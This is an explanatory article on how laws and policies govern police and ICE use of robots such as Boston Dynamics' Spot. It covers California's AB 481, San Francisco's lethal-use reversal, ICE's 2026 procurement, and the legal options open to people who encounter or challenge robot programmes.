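California's AB 481 requires a police department to get its elected governing body to approve a use policy before it buys or uses a robot, and to report on the equipment every year. The law doesn't forbid armed robots. John Lindsay-Poland of the American Friends Service Committee, who monitors how departments apply it, told Fortune that many approved policies were vague about armed robots, and that some departments might assume they had permission to use them. Oakland police dropped a proposal to arm robots after public opposition.

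Other states have mostly legislated on aerial drones. North Dakota banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015, after legislators weakened a bill that would have banned less-lethal ones too. Such laws usually define a drone as an aircraft, so they wouldn't stop police from arming a ground robot. A Massachusetts bill introduced in 2023, with support from Boston Dynamics and the American Civil Liberties Union, would have banned most weapons on drones and ground robots, with exceptions for the military and bomb disposal. It didn't pass in that legislative session.

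In Britain, general rules for armed police can cover much of this. The European court's standard applies there, and police forces must refer deaths during their operations to an independent investigator. Armed operations have designated commanders, who record their decisions. Police in England and Wales also need the home secretary's approval for new kinds of less-lethal weapon.

| Rules | Trained operator | Who authorises use | Record | Stop function |
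|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2022 (reversed) | Yes | One of three senior officers, for lethal force | Annual report under state law | Not mentioned |
| San Francisco, since January 2023 | Yes, after a six-week FBI course | The tactical and bomb-disposal command; lethal use banned | Log of every deployment | Not mentioned |
| California's AB 481 | Policy must describe training | Elected body approves the equipment, not each use | Annual report | Not required |
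| British rules for armed operations | Yes, for armed officers | Designated commanders | Log of commanders' decisions | No specific rule for robots |

Supervisors can learn from a deployment log that a robot went into a building. A command log, stored with the video, would also show what the operator could see and when the operator pressed each button. In Dallas, it would have recorded both failed attempts to detonate the charge.

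A stop function would be easier to provide for a police robot than for one guarding a Ukrainian road, because police usually operate their robots from nearby for a few hours at most and rarely face jamming. A city could require the weapon to become safe within a second of losing contact, and require a second officer with a separate stop control to watch the video. Neither rule would have saved Johnson, since police intended to kill him, but both could help prevent a mistaken killing.

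### What immigration enforcement bought

A city's rules don't bind federal agencies such as US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which announced in August 2026 that it planned to buy Spot robots from Boston Dynamics.

The procurement record, published on 27 August, was a forecast rather than an order, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition* (2026). It described a purchase worth $1 million to $2 million without competing bids. At Spot's list price of about $75,000, that would buy 13 to 26 robots, or fewer after paying for accessories and support. The record listed the location as Fort Benning, an Army base in Georgia, but didn't explain why. Caldwell's *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push* (2026) reports that ICE published a separate market-research notice for four-legged robots, which didn't commit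 it to buying any.

By the end of September ICE had a contract to use Spot to search hazardous places such as tunnels at the south-western border, according to *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* (Terpstra, 2026). This fits the purpose given in the original record, "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment", as quoted in ABC News' *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026). The record didn't mention weapons. Berkemeyer reported that a senior official at ICE's parent department had told NBC News the robots wouldn't make arrests.

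Critics worry about what ICE might do with the robots later. In FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*, Will Owen of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project objected to giving the agency "a camera-equipped canine that can open doors". Others asked about facial recognition and how long ICE would keep the video. Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, said agents might use robots to corral migrants. There is no public evidence that ICE has armed a Spot or used one against a crowd.

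Surveillance is a more immediate concern than an armed robot, because ICE's purchase included cameras. ICE could also plausibly use the robots for more than tunnels. Another federal agency, the ATF, which enforces gun and explosives laws, sought four-legged robots to help its tactical teams carry out high-risk warrants (ATF, 2024).

Boston Dynamics' terms ban weapons and require American police to adopt and publish a policy on Spot before using it, according to NHPR's *ICE plans to buy robot dogs made in Mass* (2026). The policy requirement could be more useful than the weapons ban, since the public could hold ICE to a published policy. But the company didn't answer questions about what it would do if a customer broke its terms. Eddington argued that during an abuse, people would depend on the ICE operator's restraint and on accountability afterwards, not on the manufacturer. That's probably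 right, since the company wouldn't see the abuse.

### What a person facing a police robot can do

Someone who meets a police robot has few lawful ways to stop it, and it is usually safest to stay back and keep their hands visible. Many police robots have microphones and speakers, so a person can say they are surrendering, ask for a human officer or explain that they can't follow an instruction. The operator may not be able to see them clearly.

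People can generally film police in public as long as they don't get in the way, a right that most federal appeals courts have recognised. They can also refuse consent to a search. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they took a drug-sniffing dog onto a homeowner's porch. Sending a robot with cameras into the house would almost certainly be a search too, so police would normally need a warrant, consent or an emergency. If they enter without any of these, it is safer to challenge the entry in court than to resist physically, which could lead to charges or get someone hurt.

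Federal law bans private individuals from using radio jammers, even on their own property, so they cannot legally jam a police robot. It also bans selling jammers to the public. Violators face large fines, loss of the equipment and possibly prison. The ban makes sense for safety because a jammer can block emergency calls as well as the robot's radio. Taking over a police robot's controls could break computer-crime laws.

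Blocking, covering or damaging the robot could also bring criminal charges. In California, for example, obstructing an officer carries up to a year in jail. Deliberately causing more than $1,000 of damage to federal property can carry up to ten years in prison, and one of ICE's robots would easily cost more than that. A person who broke a robot to save someone's life could plead self-defence or necessity, but they would be doing so after an arrest, and there is little precedent for either defence in a case involving a police robot.

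### Stopping a robot programme

A person injured by a city's robot, or the family of someone it killed, can sue the city and its officers for violating the victim's constitutional rights. Individual officers often avoid paying damages because of *qualified immunity*, which protects them unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. This favours police in the first cases involving a new technology. Cities don't have this immunity, but they are liable only if their own policy or custom caused the violation. A written policy allowing lethal robots would therefore make a city easier to sue. The Supreme Court has made it very hard to sue individual federal agents for damages, although people can sometimes sue the federal government itself.

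Getting a court to stop a programme before it hurts someone is harder still. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop asked for an order limiting chokeholds. The Supreme Court refused because he couldn't show that police were likely to choke him again. Someone trying to block an armed robot would likewise have to show that police were likely to use it against them. A better argument in California might be that a department had skipped the approval required by AB 481, since a judge could decide that without predicting whom the robot would harm.

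Elected bodies have more direct power. San Francisco's supervisors review police equipment every year and can refuse to renew its authorisation, and Congress can attach conditions to ICE's budget. Public pressure sometimes works without a vote. New York police cancelled their contract for Spot in 2021 after protests, but the city brought the robot back two years later under a new mayor.
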